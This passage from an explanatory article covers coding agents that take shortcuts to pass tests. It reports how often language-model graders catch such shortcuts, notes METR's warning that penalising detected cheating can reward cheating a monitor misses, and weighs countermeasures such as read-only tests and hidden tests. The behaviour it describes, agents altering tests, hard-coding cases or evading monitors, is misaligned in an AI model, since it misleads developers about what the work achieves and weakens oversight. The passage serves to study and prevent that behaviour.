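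The user also has to be able to answer the questions. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the problem would not know. Researchers are now training models to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks, and uses the results to design the training. *InfoPO* (2026) tests similar training in eight simulated environments, including travel planning and a game of working out what a vague request means.

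Neither remedy helps much when an agent already knows what the user wants and takes a shortcut anyway. In that case, developers can use a person or a second model as a grader, to judge intent by reading the change as well as running the tests. Such graders make mistakes. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for shortcuts, the models caught 86 to 89 per cent of them on short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work. People also disagree with each other. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once merged, so a grader that copied one maintainer's judgement perfectly might still make decisions that another disliked.

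Using these graders in training could also teach a model that aims for high scores to cheat in ways the graders overlook. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them in the scoring software, without penalising the model for having used them.

Some precautions have much smaller drawbacks. Making the test files read-only stops an agent from altering them and leaves its legitimate work largely unaffected, although it can still hard-code a case. Letting the agent hand the task back to a person also has little downside, and it sharply reduced shortcuts in two of the models that Zhong and colleagues tested. Hiding all the tests cut successful shortcuts to almost none, but the models then solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information.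 The programmer with the calendar could compromise by showing the agent the test for 1900 and hiding the tests for 2000 and 2100.
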